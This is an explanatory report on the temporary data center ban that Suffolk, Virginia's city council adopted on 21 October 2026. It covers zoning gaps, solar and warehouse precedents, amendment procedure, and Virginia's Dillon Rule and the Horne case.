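# Suffolk, Virginia's temporary ban on data centers

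## What Suffolk's council decided on 21 October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the city council of Suffolk, Virginia, voted 8-0 to temporarily ban data centers, which are buildings that house computer servers with their power and cooling equipment. The ban stops data center projects until the city has rules for them, and it has no reported end date. Davis (2026) wrote in *Suffolk City Council approves temporary moratorium on data centers* that it halts applications "until further notice". Planners call this a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting, considering or approving applications. Suffolk had no data center project to stop, and nobody had proposed one when city staff began work on the rules in May.

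Councilmember John Rector, who had called for a pause in June, said the step was important "given the impact that data centers are having on communities" across Virginia and perhaps the whole country. Suffolk had no data center project of its own, so he was relying on what had happened elsewhere. McNamara (2026), in *Suffolk approves temporary data center ban*, reported for the public radio station WHRO that the ban gives the city time to make sure future projects arrive on terms "agreeable to Suffolk and not to the data center operators". Neither reason is an argument for a permanent ban, and the second assumes that data centers will come eventually and that a city does better if it sets its conditions before the first developer arrives.

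Nobody on the council voted against the measure. Whether any resident, landowner or company spoke against it at the meeting is unclear.

### What the ban covers

In June the council asked its planning commission for a change to the Unified Development Ordinance (UDO), Suffolk's code of zoning and development rules. The commission is an appointed body that holds hearings on zoning changes and makes recommendations. The change would prohibit data centers "in all zoning districts until proper regulations are established", according to Govly's *Suffolk City Council Meeting (6-3-26)* (2026), a meeting summary from a company that tracks government contracts. The proposal advanced at the planning commission in September, as McNamara reported in *Suffolk is one step closer to temporarily banning data centers* (2026), and returned to the council for the October vote.

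If the council adopted in October what it had asked for in June, the ban is a change to the zoning code itself, and the halt on applications follows from it. Press accounts, including Davis's and one from News From The States, a news site on state politics, emphasize the pause on new applications. The two measures have nearly the same effect on developers, who can't build under either. But under a prohibition the city can accept an application and refuse it because the code forbids the use, while under a halt on applications staff don't process it at all. This difference may affect whether state law permits the ban.

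Four points about the adopted wording are unknown:

- how it defines a data center
- whether it has a size threshold
- whether it covers expansions of existing facilities
- whether it reaches server rooms inside other businesses

The definition matters most, because the other three partly depend on it. Suffolk's planners had been working on one since the spring. Govly (2026) lists a planning department update on 6 May about defining data centers as a land use in the UDO. A temporary ban could use that draft, or it could leave the term undefined and rely on its ordinary meaning, which is broad. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*, prepared for the North Carolina city's own moratorium debate, describes data centers as ranging from an IT closet in an office building to the largest stand-alone facilities. Under that reading, a ban would cover many ordinary offices, including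 dental practices.

A city can narrow the term "data center" in more than one way. Rochester, New Hampshire, held a hearing in August on a definition based on main purpose. The City of Rochester's *City Council Holds Public Hearing to Discuss Data Centers in Rochester* (2026) gives the definition as any building, campus or part of one "used primarily" for housing and running servers and handling digital data, along with the supporting cooling, backup power and energy storage. The definition also lists exclusions. Cleveland, Ohio, instead limited the scope of its pause. The City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026) describes a measure that covers only new "standalone, principal-use" projects. In zoning, a principal use is the main use of a site, so Cleveland's pause would presumably not apply to a hospital with servers in its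 basement. It is unclear whether Suffolk's ban would apply to one, though it seems unlikely that the council meant to stop a bank from replacing its servers.

Before the June vote, Mayor Mike Duman said the pause would apply to data centers of any size, "big ones, little ones, baby ones", as quoted in WHRO's *Suffolk to temporarily ban data centers* (2026). Virginia Beach Mayor Bobby Dyer took a narrower position that month, saying the city should refuse the larger centers. Duman's remark suggests that Suffolk set no size threshold, but he made it four months before the October vote, and the text could have changed in between.

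There is nothing comparable on expansions. The point would matter only to an organization that already runs a data center in Suffolk and wants to expand it, but it would determine whether that organization could go ahead.

### The city

Suffolk is in Hampton Roads, the metropolitan region around the mouth of the James River in southeastern Virginia, which also includes Norfolk, Virginia Beach and Chesapeake. It had about 94,000 residents at the 2020 census. With about 400 square miles of land, it is Virginia's largest city by area because it merged in 1974 with the neighboring city of Nansemond, which had been a rural county until shortly before. Suffolk has suburbs and warehouses in the north and a lot of farmland, forest and swamp further south, down to the North Carolina line. Developers of very large buildings tend to look for large, flat, thinly settled parcels near a big metropolitan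 area.

An elected council governs Suffolk and hires a city manager to run the administration. Each of the seven boroughs elects one member, and the whole city elects the mayor, who also votes. The October vote was unanimous, with all eight members voting.

Virginia's cities are independent of its counties, so no county government shares the zoning decision with Suffolk. The city is instead subject to the state, whose legislature, the General Assembly, grants its charter. The charter's text on the Virginia Legislative Information System has separate sections on the powers to charge reasonable fees for special services and to take land by eminent domain.

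### Data centers and the demand from AI

Organizations have run data centers for decades, mostly modest ones, for payroll, email, websites and bank records. Local governments are worried about a newer kind, the hyperscale data center, a very large facility that serves AI and cloud computing (renting out computing power over the internet). According to Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to slow or stop such projects, these buildings hold thousands of servers and often cover more than a million square feet, about the area of seventeen American football fields. The companies behind their expansion include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta.

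AI raises demand for data centers in two ways. First, training a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months while the system adjusts billions of internal numbers to fit its training data. The chips exchange results constantly, so they work best close together, which favors a few huge sites over many small ones. Second, each answer from a finished model takes fresh computation in a data center, so the load grows with the number of users and the length of the tasks they give it. The chips also draw a lot of power in a small space, and nearly all of it becomes heat that the building has to remove.

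Data centers draw complaints about electricity, water and noise. WHRO reported that the U.S. Department of Energy expects them to use 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, but that is the top of the department's range, which starts at 6.7%. The share in 2023 was about 4.4%, so even the low estimate would be an increase of about half in five years.

WHRO reported that one data center in Prince William County, in northern Virginia, uses an average of 18,000 gallons of water a day. That is about as much as sixty average American households, at roughly 300 gallons each, and is not remarkable for an industrial site. Bigger buildings and other cooling designs can use far more, so a city can't predict the next applicant's water use from this one average. Data centers also produce a constant hum.

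In return, localities get mainly tax revenue. Virginia localities tax business equipment, and data centers contain a lot of expensive equipment. Prince William County has used the money to offset property taxes and give schools millions more, and Henrico County, next to Richmond, has put its share into a multimillion-dollar affordable housing fund. This local revenue fits poorly with what Local Progress tells officials in its guide, that the promised economic benefits "rarely materialize" and that large tax breaks drain public budgets. Virginia does give data centers tax breaks, but the ones in dispute this year were state incentives. Governor Abigail Spanberger and Louise Lucas, the president pro tempore of the state senate, disagreed over them so sharply that the state budget stalled in June. A county can therefore benefit financially from an arrangement that costs the state money, which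 partly explains why local governments in Virginia have not all reached the same view of the industry.

Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Hampton Roads has far fewer, but companies want to land more undersea cables on its coast to carry data across the Atlantic. The cables need data centers on shore, so WHRO expects more pressure to build data centers in the region.

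### How zoning works

Localities, Virginia's word for cities, counties and towns with their own governments, use zoning to control what people build and where. A zoning map divides the land into districts, such as residential, agricultural, business and industrial. For each district, the zoning text lists the uses the locality permits and the standards a building has to meet, including height and setbacks. A setback is the minimum distance between a building or machine and a property line or neighboring use.

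There are two ways to get a permitted use approved. Staff must approve a by-right use if it meets the written standards. The council does not vote on it and cannot refuse a project because the neighbors dislike it. Other permitted uses need a conditional use permit, which some Virginia counties call a special use permit or special exception. The elected body decides each application after public hearings, and can refuse it or approve it with conditions on matters such as noise or hours of operation.

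Suffolk's council used both categories at one meeting in March, as Govly's *Suffolk City Council Meeting (3-18-26)* (2026) shows. It made commercial stables a by-right use in certain districts, so a future stable there only has to meet the standards. It also extended a conditional use permit for one wedding venue.

Which approval route applies can matter more than anything else in the code, as Suffolk's neighbor Chesapeake shows. Its council was able to reject a 350,000-square-foot data center in 2025, after public opposition, because the project had come before it for a vote. On much other land in the city, a developer could have built a data center without asking the council. The city attorney explained this July, in WTKR's *Chesapeake City Council votes to pause any data center decisions*, that data centers were a by-right use in office and institutional districts and in some business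 and industrial districts. In August the council voted unanimously to close that loophole, as WVTF's *Chesapeake moves to restrict data center development, Virginia Beach presses pause* (2026) describes. The attorney had said the change would require a conditional use permit in those districts, so that each proposal comes before elected members.

Chesapeake did this by text amendment, a change to the wording of the zoning code. Unlike a rezoning, which changes the map for one parcel, usually at its owner's request, a text amendment applies to every parcel in the districts it names, whether or not anyone has plans for them. The planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and then the council holds its own hearing and votes.

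The measure that Suffolk's council requested in June was also a text amendment, but a blunter one than Chesapeake's. It prohibits data centers in all districts, so staff cannot approve them by right and the council cannot grant them conditional use permits. Front Royal, a town in the north of the state, is also drafting a ban in all of its districts, according to News From The States. Suffolk's ban lasts only until the city amends the UDO to allow data centers on terms it chooses. The UDO had never named data centers, and planners had warned that parts of it could be read to allow them wherever warehouses were allowed.

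## Why Suffolk acted before any developer applied

Kevin Wyne, Suffolk's planning director, briefed the council on data centers on 6 May 2026. According to WHRO's *Suffolk working on data center regulations*, he described a possible gap in the city's Unified Development Ordinance and said the data center market was moving toward Suffolk. The gap would have mattered little if no developers were likely to use it.

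### Checking the code for gaps

Suffolk's UDO did not list data centers, but that did not necessarily prohibit them. Zoneomics' *Use Regulations*, a commercial copy of the relevant UDO section with amendments through September 2024, shows that Suffolk presumes any unlisted use to be prohibited. When someone proposes one, however, the zoning administrator, a staff official, decides without a council vote whether it is "materially similar" to a listed use. If it is, the rules for the listed use apply to it too.

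Wyne's concern was that data centers could count as warehouses, so the next step is to look up where warehouses can go. Leaving aside self-storage, the UDO allows them in three of its 22 districts:

| Type of warehouse | CP (business park) | M-1 (light industrial) | M-2 (heavy industrial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor storage, with indoor or outdoor loading docks | Conditional use permit | By right | By right |
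| Outdoor storage or loading | Prohibited | Conditional use permit | By right |
| Warehousing and distribution | Prohibited | By right | By right |

If the administrator treated a data center as an ordinary indoor warehouse, its developer could build in either industrial district without a council vote. But the agricultural district does not allow warehouses, so a developer there would have needed a rezoning, which the council can refuse. That district covers about 161,000 acres, well over half the city, according to city planners' figures in the Suffolk News-Herald's *Amendment on solar energy facilities passed by Suffolk Planning Commission* (2023).

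The warehouse reading probably would not have held up even on industrial land. Under the UDO, the administrator may find two uses materially similar if they pass two tests. Both must belong to the same five-digit class in the North American Industry Classification System, the government's standard list of industries, and the new use must not generate over ten percent more vehicle trips than other uses in the district. A data center has few workers and deliveries, so it would easily pass the trip test, but it would fail the industry test because the system puts data centers under computing infrastructure and data processing, and warehouses in a different sector.

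On a strict reading, then, Suffolk already prohibited data centers. The planners still had reason to worry, because the word "may" arguably lets the administrator find similarity on other grounds, and a developer could appeal a refusal. But Suffolk's gap was less clear than Chesapeake's.

Even a data center allowed by right might have needed the council's approval for its substation. The UDO requires a conditional use permit for an electric transformer station in every district, unless other law exempts it, and a large data center usually needs a substation. It is unclear whether a substation owned by the electric utility would be exempt.

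### Signs of demand

Wyne said that demand had started to "trickle down the 95 corridor", referring to Interstate 95, which runs south from northern Virginia through Richmond. It had reached the east side of Richmond, about 80 miles from Suffolk, and was getting closer to Hampton Roads. The project that Chesapeake rejected in 2025 is better evidence that demand was nearing Suffolk, because Chesapeake borders Suffolk and the project got as far as a council vote.

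The undersea cables are a less direct sign, because the region's transatlantic cables come ashore at Virginia Beach and Suffolk has no ocean coast. Virginia Beach also seems willing to keep the buildings the cables need. In June, its council asked staff to draft a ban on traditional and hyperscale data centers, but cable facilities could still seek conditional use permits, as could colocation facilities, where many customers rent space for their own servers (Janney, 2026, *Virginia Beach City Council voices support for citywide ban*). If the cables bring anything to Suffolk, it may be the larger data centers that Virginia Beach does not want.

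Council members were pleased in May that staff had started before anyone proposed a data center in Suffolk. No proposal seems to have arrived since. Duman referred to "any future data center development" in June, according to WHRO, and McNamara wrote about future projects in October. But a developer can look for land, or sign an option to buy it, long before filing anything public.

### The Stratford Solar case

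Duman said in June that Suffolk should avoid repeating what had happened with solar farms. The Virginia Clean Economy Act of 2020 requires Dominion, the region's main electric utility, to generate all of its electricity from renewable sources by 2045. Solar companies looked for rural land, and many localities had weak rules for solar farms.

Stratford Solar, a 15-megawatt solar farm on White Marsh Road in Suffolk, began operating in 2022. WHRO's *As Suffolk sees growing solar farm footprints, leaders will consider another proposal* (2024) gives the fullest account of the noise problem there. The developer, Pine Gate Renewables, put several inverters near the fence along the road. Inverters turn the panels' direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses, and they whir while running. Tiffany Alexander, whose family has owned the farm across the road for a century, said she could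 hear them indoors with the windows shut. The family arranged to pay a contractor $11,000 for soundproofing.

City staff visited and confirmed the problem. The company then put hay bales in front of the inverter closest to the road. The city said this had significantly reduced the noise, but the Alexanders said they heard no difference. In WTKR's *Neighbors' noise complaints over Suffolk solar farm persist*, Tiffany's husband, Shane, said it was "not really a decibel thing" and that the pitch bothered him.

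Duman apologized to the couple at a council meeting in November 2024 and said the city had had very few guidelines to go by. Councilmember Shelley Butler Barlow said, "That's on us because it took a while to reinforce the ordinances," according to Suffolk News-Herald's *Council delays vote on new solar farm amid noise concerns*.

The 2020 law probably matters less here than Duman's account suggests, because the Stratford project was under way before it passed. Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Stratford Solar Center, LLC (Reg. No. 0000153) Small Renewable Energy Project (Solar)* (2020) shows that the state posted the project's notice of intent on 20 February 2020. The governor did not sign the act until April, though the developer may have seen it coming.

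A bigger problem with using Stratford to justify closing a by-right gap is that solar farms were not a by-right use in Suffolk. The rules in force in 2023 required a conditional use permit for every one, and WTKR counted nine that the council had approved by spring 2025. The council therefore almost certainly voted on Stratford, and could have protected the neighbors by telling the developer to keep the inverters away from the road. It seems not to have done so, presumably because nobody at the city realized how much the inverters' position mattered. This supports taking time to study data centers before approving any, and it also suggests that requiring a permit would not be enough by itself.

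### The stricter solar rules

Suffolk tightened its solar rules in stages. The earlier rules required a minimum setback of 50 feet. In November 2023 the planning commission backed a proposal to require setbacks of 150 feet from roads and 100 feet from residential properties, and to limit solar farms to 0.5% of agricultural land. By December 2024 the city had adopted a cap of about 1,600 acres, or 1%, and required a noise study before approval.

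Stricter noise and setback rules followed in 2025. That spring, Wyne said he wanted to ban inverters on the perimeter of a site. GZA, an engineering firm that studied noise for a proposed Suffolk solar farm, gives the city's limit as 45 dB(A) at residential property lines within 500 feet of any equipment. That is 45 decibels, adjusted for human hearing, or about as loud as a refrigerator. The city adds penalties for tonal noise, the steady, single-pitch sound that Shane Alexander had complained about. The final setback distances are unclear. The 150 and 100 feet come from the 2023 proposal, and the council may have changed them, since it doubled the proposal's cap.

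GZA modeled the noise from its client's project at 18 to 28 dB(A), so a well-planned solar farm can easily meet the limit, but meeting it does not guarantee approval. In July 2026 the council unanimously rejected a 3-megawatt farm on Old Myrtle Road, although its inverters would have been in the middle of the site and a study estimated the noise at 15 decibels below the maximum, according to WHRO's *Suffolk rejects small solar farm that drew neighbors' opposition* (2026). An earlier proposal on White Marsh Road had also failed after neighbors complained about Stratford, according to Suffolk News-Herald's *Council strikes down solar farm amid noise concerns* (2025). The council did approve a farm on Crittenden Road after its developer promised to keep noisy equipment over 1,000 feet from the nearest residents, according to Suffolk News-Herald's *Council approves solar farm along Crittenden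 Road*.

So Stratford hurt later solar companies as well as its neighbors. Data center companies might similarly benefit if Suffolk's first data center is quiet.

Suffolk may not be able to keep all of its solar rules. New state laws prohibit localities from imposing blanket bans or caps on solar farms, which puts Suffolk's 1% cap in doubt. Section 15.2-2288.8 of the Code of Virginia also contains a setback range of 50 to 75 feet from the property lines of neighbors outside a project. The General Assembly could limit local rules on data centers in the same way.

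### The warehouse disputes

Warehouses are a closer precedent because, until November 2023, they were allowed by right in both industrial districts even though the UDO had no standards specifically for them. Suffolk News-Herald's *Suffolk City Council greenlights warehouse regulations amendment* (2023) describes the hearing at which the council added standards. The new rules covered truck routes, truck parking and landscaping, and required developers to limit noise with either a sound barrier or a larger setback of 60 feet.

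Elizabeth Bowell, a resident, said that activity at a nearby UPS center sometimes began at 4 a.m., and that the rules would not help people who already lived with the problem. Citizen's Voice, a local group, said the city had weakened the draft, apparently for warehouse developers. Wyne answered that the city had limited room to regulate by-right development. If it went too far, a landowner could argue that it had in effect taken the property, and governments have to pay for property they take. Rector supported the rules as "much better than nothing".

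Besides complaining at hearings, some groups filed lawsuits against large warehouses in Suffolk, according to WHRO's report on the May briefing. The report does not name the cases or give their outcomes, so it is hard to tell whether the suits concerned the by-right rules or projects that the council had approved.

### Was it reasonable to act this early?

The main argument for acting early is that new rules usually come too late to cover the first project. A developer whose project gets far enough under the old code may acquire a vested right, which is a landowner's legal protection against later changes in zoning rules. The city could then apply its new rules to later data centers but not to that one.

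A pause is also easier to pass when no developer is there to fight it. The town of Brookhaven, New York, had no definition of data centers in its code either, but it already had a proposal for a project worth over $1 billion. The developer opposed the pause and argued that the town could already review such projects properly, according to Fire Island News' *Brookhaven approves 18-month data center moratorium after marathon hearing*. Suffolk avoided that fight, and no company can easily claim that the city changed the rules to stop its project.

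Because no developer has applied, the ban's costs are small. Owners of industrial land lose one kind of possible buyer, and the city could miss out on tax revenue if a developer goes elsewhere. That risk was real in May, when other localities in Hampton Roads were trying to attract data centers, but it shrank over the summer as Chesapeake adopted a pause and Virginia Beach considered one. WTKR's *Virginia Beach considers 12-month pause on new data center applications* quotes Joash Schulman, a Virginia Beach councilman, who wanted to avoid "undesirable by-right outcomes".

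Bloomberg Government's *Birmingham Vote on Data Center Pause Highlights Search for Rules*, about the Alabama city, noted that supporters of the industry object to singling it out for rules that may not be needed. The objection has some merit in Suffolk, where the code arguably prohibited data centers already. But the ban took very little away from anyone if that reading is right, and it closed a gap if the reading is wrong. The bigger risk seems to be delay, because no applicant is pressing the city to finish the rules. Planners also have to write them without a local project to test them on, and Rector said in May that the city might not get them completely right the first time.

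Solar farms are a good comparison for data centers on noise but a poor one on most other things. Both produce a steady hum that can annoy neighbors even when it is not very loud. But the Alexanders heard the inverters from sunrise to sunset, while a data center needs cooling all night. Moving a few inverters to the middle of a field is also simpler than moving cooling equipment away from the building it cools. And Suffolk's experience with solar farms is little help in judging the electricity and water that a data center uses.

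Warehouses resemble data centers mainly as buildings. Savannah, Georgia, evidently considers it plausible to convert one into the other, since an ordinance before its city council in August would prohibit converting warehouses of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers, according to City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026). But the two affect neighbors differently. Suffolk wrote its warehouse standards mostly to control trucks, and a data center needs few trucks once it is built. If the city had approved a data center as a warehouse, the developer would have had to submit a truck routing plan, but the standards would not have limited the data center's use of electricity or water.

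## Getting a pause through the planning commission and the council

A Virginia city follows the same steps to prohibit a use temporarily as it does to prohibit one permanently. The zoning text amendment needs a formal start, public notice, hearings and a vote. Most of the rules are in section 15.2-2285 of the Code of Virginia, *Preparation and adoption of zoning ordinance and map and amendments thereto; appeal*, and those on public notice are in section 15.2-2204, *Advertisement of plans, ordinances, etc.; joint public hearings*.

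Suffolk took 126 days, or exactly 18 weeks, to get from the council's request to its vote.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Council asks the commission for an amendment | 0 |
| 21 July | Commission holds its first meeting after the request | 34 |
| 18 August | Commission schedules a hearing | 62 |
| 15 September (probable) | Commission holds the hearing and makes its recommendation | 90 |
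| 21 October | Council votes | 126 |

The September date is an inference. The commission met on the third Tuesday of July and August, and on Wednesday, 16 September, WHRO reported the outcome of the hearing.

### Starting the amendment

Under section 15.2-2286, a council can start a text amendment by resolution, and a planning commission by motion. The resolution or motion must state a public purpose, such as the general welfare or good zoning practice. Zoneomics' *Amendments*, a copy of one Virginia town's rules, has the same two routes and also requires the council to state its purpose.

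That same month, Prince William County's supervisors voted 7-0 to begin changing the district where data centers are a by-right use (*Res. No. 26-374*, 2026). They attached a draft of the new text and rescinded an earlier version of the amendment, which they had started in March. Attaching a draft lets landowners and the commission see from the first day what the county has in mind.

It is less clear when Suffolk's process began. Rector called for a pause early in June, and Govly lists a motion on 3 June to request a prohibition in all districts. But WHRO reports that the council made that request on 17 June, and Govly's *Suffolk City Council Meeting (6-17-26)* (2026) also lists a motion that day for the commission to draft data center amendments. The council may have voted twice, perhaps first to have staff prepare the request and then to make it. 17 June is the safer start date because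 two accounts support it.

Duman said before the 17 June vote that the city needed safeguards "to protect the environment, our infrastructure, our taxpayers and our quality of life". Those reasons would easily count as a public purpose if the motion included them.

Making the request on 17 June instead of 3 June may have delayed the commission's review by five weeks. If the commission kept to its third-Tuesday schedule, it met on 16 June, the day before the council's request, and not again until 21 July. A request on 3 June could have reached the June meeting.

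### The planning commission's part

A council must refer a proposed zoning amendment to the planning commission before adopting it. The commission has to hold at least one public hearing, and it can change the text in response to what it hears. Its recommendation doesn't bind the council.

The commission also cannot block an amendment by delaying. State law gives it 100 days from its first meeting after the referral and treats silence after that as approval. Counting from 21 July, Suffolk's commission had until 29 October, and it finished in about 56 days. If the referral instead came on 3 June and the commission first met on 16 June, the deadline was 24 September, and the commission still finished in time. The 100 days may not have started in June at all, because they run from the referral of a proposed amendment, and the council may have had only an idea for one then.

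A council can set a shorter deadline. On 23 June, a few days after Suffolk's request, Front Royal's council rejected a proposal to allow data centers by special use permit in one industrial zone. The same motion gave staff and the town's commission 60 days to prepare a prohibition in every district, according to Royal Examiner's *Town Council Begins Process for Data Center Prohibition*.

There is no sign that Suffolk set a deadline, and 62 of the 126 days passed before the commission scheduled a hearing. Govly's *Suffolk Planning Commission Meeting (7-21-26)* (2026) describes a July agenda of mostly permits, including one for a commercial kennel. Govly's *Suffolk Planning Commission Meeting (8-18-26)* (2026) shows that in August the commission recommended new Chesapeake Bay regulations and a policy limiting the acreage of large solar farms. The commission also scheduled the data center hearing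 that month.

Much of this other work came from the state. On 3 June the council had heard a long briefing on new laws about accessory dwellings, solar farms and battery storage, all of which required the city to amend its ordinances, so the planners had a real backlog. But a complete prohibition takes only a few sentences to write, and progress that summer was slow given Rector's reason for requesting the pause, which was to keep the city from being "blindsided" by a developer's application before staff finished the permanent rules.

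### Public notice and the September hearing

The city must advertise an amendment before the commission can recommend it. A 2024 revision of the notice rules requires two newspaper notices, the first no more than 28 days before the meeting and the second at least seven days before. The city does not have to print the full amendment in the notices, but it must tell people where to read it. If the hearing took place on 15 September, it came 28 days after the commission scheduled it, which left plenty of time for both notices.

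Owners of industrial land probably got no letter about the proposed ban. State law requires written notice for rezonings and for text changes that reduce the number of homes an owner can build, according to Loudoun County's *Public Notice Requirements*, and a data center ban neither rezones land nor reduces that number. An owner who hoped to sell to a data center developer could therefore lose that chance with only a newspaper notice as warning, though the press had covered Suffolk's proposal since June.

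The commission advanced the ban, but it is unclear what the vote count was or who spoke at the hearing. The one remark on record is from Commissioner Johnnie Edwards, whom McNamara quoted as saying the pause was for the city to have a conversation, not to "kick the can down the road and do nothing".

The procedure gives some grounds for that concern. Once the ban is in the UDO, it stays there until the council amends the code again, which takes another referral, more notices and two more hearings. The commission's 100 days would apply only after the council had referred that amendment, and these rules set no deadline for the city to begin the process.

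### The council's part

The council must advertise the amendment and hold its own hearing before it votes, so a text amendment takes at least two public hearings, as Albemarle County notes in its guide to land use law. After its hearing, the council can make appropriate changes to the text without sending it back to the planning commission. It is less certain how far those changes can go, but narrowing a proposal is safer than widening one the public has already read. In June, Suffolk had asked for the broadest possible version, a prohibition in every district, so it could narrow the proposal later.

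The council voted about 36 days after the commission's hearing. It seems to meet on the first and third Wednesdays, so it could probably have voted on 7 October and still had enough time for the notices.

Suffolk could have used a much faster process. State law lets a council and its commission hold a joint hearing, and the council gives notice once for both. A city with a draft ready could plausibly finish in about a month this way. Suffolk had little reason to rush as long as nobody applied, but it could not know in June that no applications would come.

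Permanent rules usually take longer than a simple ban. Prince William's supervisors started their current amendment on 9 June and aimed for a final vote in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Potomac Local News. That amendment has to protect existing and approved projects while requiring special use permits for later ones, so there is more to debate.

### What could have happened during the 126 days

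In June the council said it would not consider data center applications until the planners had finished their work. The UDO did not change until the October vote, so the June statement could affect only projects that needed the council's approval.

Some projects did need the council's approval. If a developer had asked to rezone farmland, for example, the council could have left the request undecided. Chesapeake's city attorney, Catherine Lindley, said Virginia law generally gives localities up to 12 months to act on such applications, according to The Daily Signal's *Chesapeake Delays Data Center Applications*. On that reading, Suffolk could have waited all 126 days and still had about eight months left to decide.

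The statement had no effect on by-right projects, because the council never votes on them. Chesapeake acknowledged this limit when it adopted its own pause, which applied only to applications that needed discretionary approval. Kenny Boddye, a Prince William supervisor, complained of a similar problem in that county's data center district, where he said projects bypassed the planning department, the commission and the board.

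This left Suffolk exposed to the problem its planners had worried about. If a developer had filed plans in July for a data center on industrial land, treating it as a kind of warehouse, the zoning administrator would have had to apply the existing code. The council's request showed what the city wanted but did not change the code, and the developer could have appealed a refusal. Ordering staff to stop accepting plans would also have been risky, because in the 1975 *Horne* case the state's highest court ruled against Fairfax County for doing that.

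The announcement could also have worked against the city. A developer still looking for land would probably have gone elsewhere after hearing of the coming ban, but one that already controlled a site had a reason to file quickly and 18 weeks to do it. No such application appears in the press coverage, so the delay seems to have done no harm. That was due more to a lack of interested developers than to anything the council did in June.

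### How a zoning amendment can fail

A court can throw out a zoning change because of how a locality adopted it, even if the change itself is lawful. In *Berry v. Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County* (2023), the Supreme Court of Virginia threw out the county's entire new zoning code for that reason.

Fairfax had spent years on the code, known as zMod, which reorganized and modernized its old one. The county's board of supervisors adopted it at an electronic meeting on 23 March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. State open-meeting law normally requires a quorum (the minimum number of members needed to do business) to gather in one place. The county relied on two pandemic exceptions, its own emergency ordinance on meetings and language in the state budget that exempted certain business from that rule.

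David Berry and other taxpayers had sued 18 days before the vote. One trial judge declined to block the adoption, and another dismissed the case. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal exactly two years after the board's vote. It held that neither exception covered the adoption of a new zoning code, and that the board's failure to follow the open-meeting rules made the code void *ab initio*, meaning it had never legally taken effect.

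By then Fairfax had been using the new code for almost 21 months. *Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Fairfax County Zoning Ordinance Amendment*, by the law firm Venable, describes the consequences. The old code came back into force. The status of rezonings and other approvals under the new code became uncertain, as did later permits that depended on them and financing and contracts that assumed the zoning was valid. The supervisors readopted the new code that May.

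Inadequate public notice can also invalidate an amendment. In 2002, Loudoun County's supervisors advertised sweeping zoning changes with a notice, quoted in an opinion on FindLaw, that they would "add, replace, modify, delete" parts of the code to carry out the county's general plan. The Virginia Supreme Court struck down the changes in 2005 because the notice had not described them well enough. The legislature has since reworded the notice rules, so it is less clear how much description a locality needs now. Suffolk's amendment was easier to describe in any case, because it did only one thing.

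The accounts of Suffolk's process show no sign of a defect like the one in *Berry*, and all eight members took part in the October vote. In June, however, the council seems to have acted by motion where state law calls for a resolution. An opponent could raise that, though a court might well accept a recorded vote.

If a court did void the ban, the damage would be smaller than in Fairfax, because a ban produces no approvals to reverse. But the old UDO, with its possible gap, would apply again, and since the ban would legally never have existed, a developer could argue that the gap had existed all along. The council would then have to advertise the ban and hold the hearings again.

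Opponents have 30 days after a zoning decision to sue, so the deadline in Suffolk was 20 November 2026. *Berry* did not settle whether the 30-day limit protects an ordinance that was void from the start, because the taxpayers in that case had sued early.

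## Whether Virginia law lets a city impose a pause

A court can strike down a city's zoning change, even if the city followed every required step, if the state never gave it the power to make that change. Temporary bans face this risk in Virginia because the state's highest court struck down a county's pause on development in 1975, and some local government lawyers still treat all such pauses as illegal. Suffolk's ban is probably lawful if the council amended the UDO to prohibit data centers, but it is harder to defend if the council told staff to stop accepting plans.

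### The Dillon Rule

Virginia follows the Dillon Rule, under which a locality has only the powers that the state expressly grants it, those necessarily implied by that grant, and those it cannot function without. In practice, a council that wants to try something new needs a state law that allows it, even if no law forbids it.

Virginia's courts have applied the rule even to small matters. In 1968 the Supreme Court of Virginia held that Virginia Beach could not charge developers a fee for examining final subdivision plats, the maps that divide land into lots, because no statute provided for one. The General Assembly then passed a law allowing the fee. The rule still shapes legal advice to local governments. In 2024 the town attorney of Smithfield, near Suffolk, told its council that it could not make old rezonings expire after years of inactivity, according to The Smithfield Times' *Rezoning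 moratorium likely illegal, county attorney says* (2024).

In 1969 a commission on revising Virginia's constitution recommended reversing the rule for cities and some counties, but the legislature refused. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* explains that Maryland's counties have broader home-rule powers. One of them, Montgomery County, paused data center permits by executive order in June 2026.

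### The *Horne* case

In January 1974 the supervisors of Fairfax County, in northern Virginia, declared that "unprecedented and rapid growth" had created emergency conditions. They adopted an Interim Development Ordinance without the notices and hearings that state law requires. The ordinance was to last almost 18 months, until 30 June 1975, during which the county would not accept applications for rezonings, special permits, preliminary subdivision plats or site plans (detailed drawings of what a developer will build on a lot).

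The supervisors wanted time to finish a new comprehensive plan and zoning code. They also wanted to prevent "a race of diligence between property owners and the County", in which owners would file plans under the old rules before the new ones took effect. In March 1974 they adopted practically the same ordinance, this time after taking all the required steps.

Landowners sued after officials rejected their plans solely because of the pause. The evidence at trial did little to support the county's fear of a rush to file plans. The public had known since February 1973 that a pause was possible, yet filings did not rise significantly in the 11 months before it began. The county also applied the pause inconsistently. It turned away 45 plans filed after the start date but accepted 107 others under guidelines that staff wrote to avoid unfair results.

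The trial judge ruled for the landowners in August 1974, finding that the emergency version was arbitrary, that the evidence showed no need for either version, that the county had no authority to adopt them, and that they broke a rule that zoning must treat each class of building uniformly within a district. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Bd. of Sup'rs of Fairfax Cty. v. Horne* (Cochran, 1975), but only on the ground that the county lacked authority.

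The county had argued that it could act under its police power, a government's general power to protect health, safety and welfare. The court answered that under the Dillon Rule, Virginia's counties have no such general power, only the powers the legislature has delegated to them.

The court then looked for a delegated power in the state's planning laws and found none. The subdivision law required prompt decisions on plats and site plans, and let a developer go to court if officials had not acted on a plat within 60 days. The zoning law allowed localities to require site plans, and it allowed temporary zoning for newly annexed land. But it did not provide for suspending the filing of site plans, and the court considered that omission significant.

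Finally, the county argued that the power was implied, and cited scholars who considered interim controls essential to good planning. The court did not dispute that such controls might be useful, but held that the legislature had struck "a delicate balance" between property rights and public welfare, and that changing it was the legislature's job.

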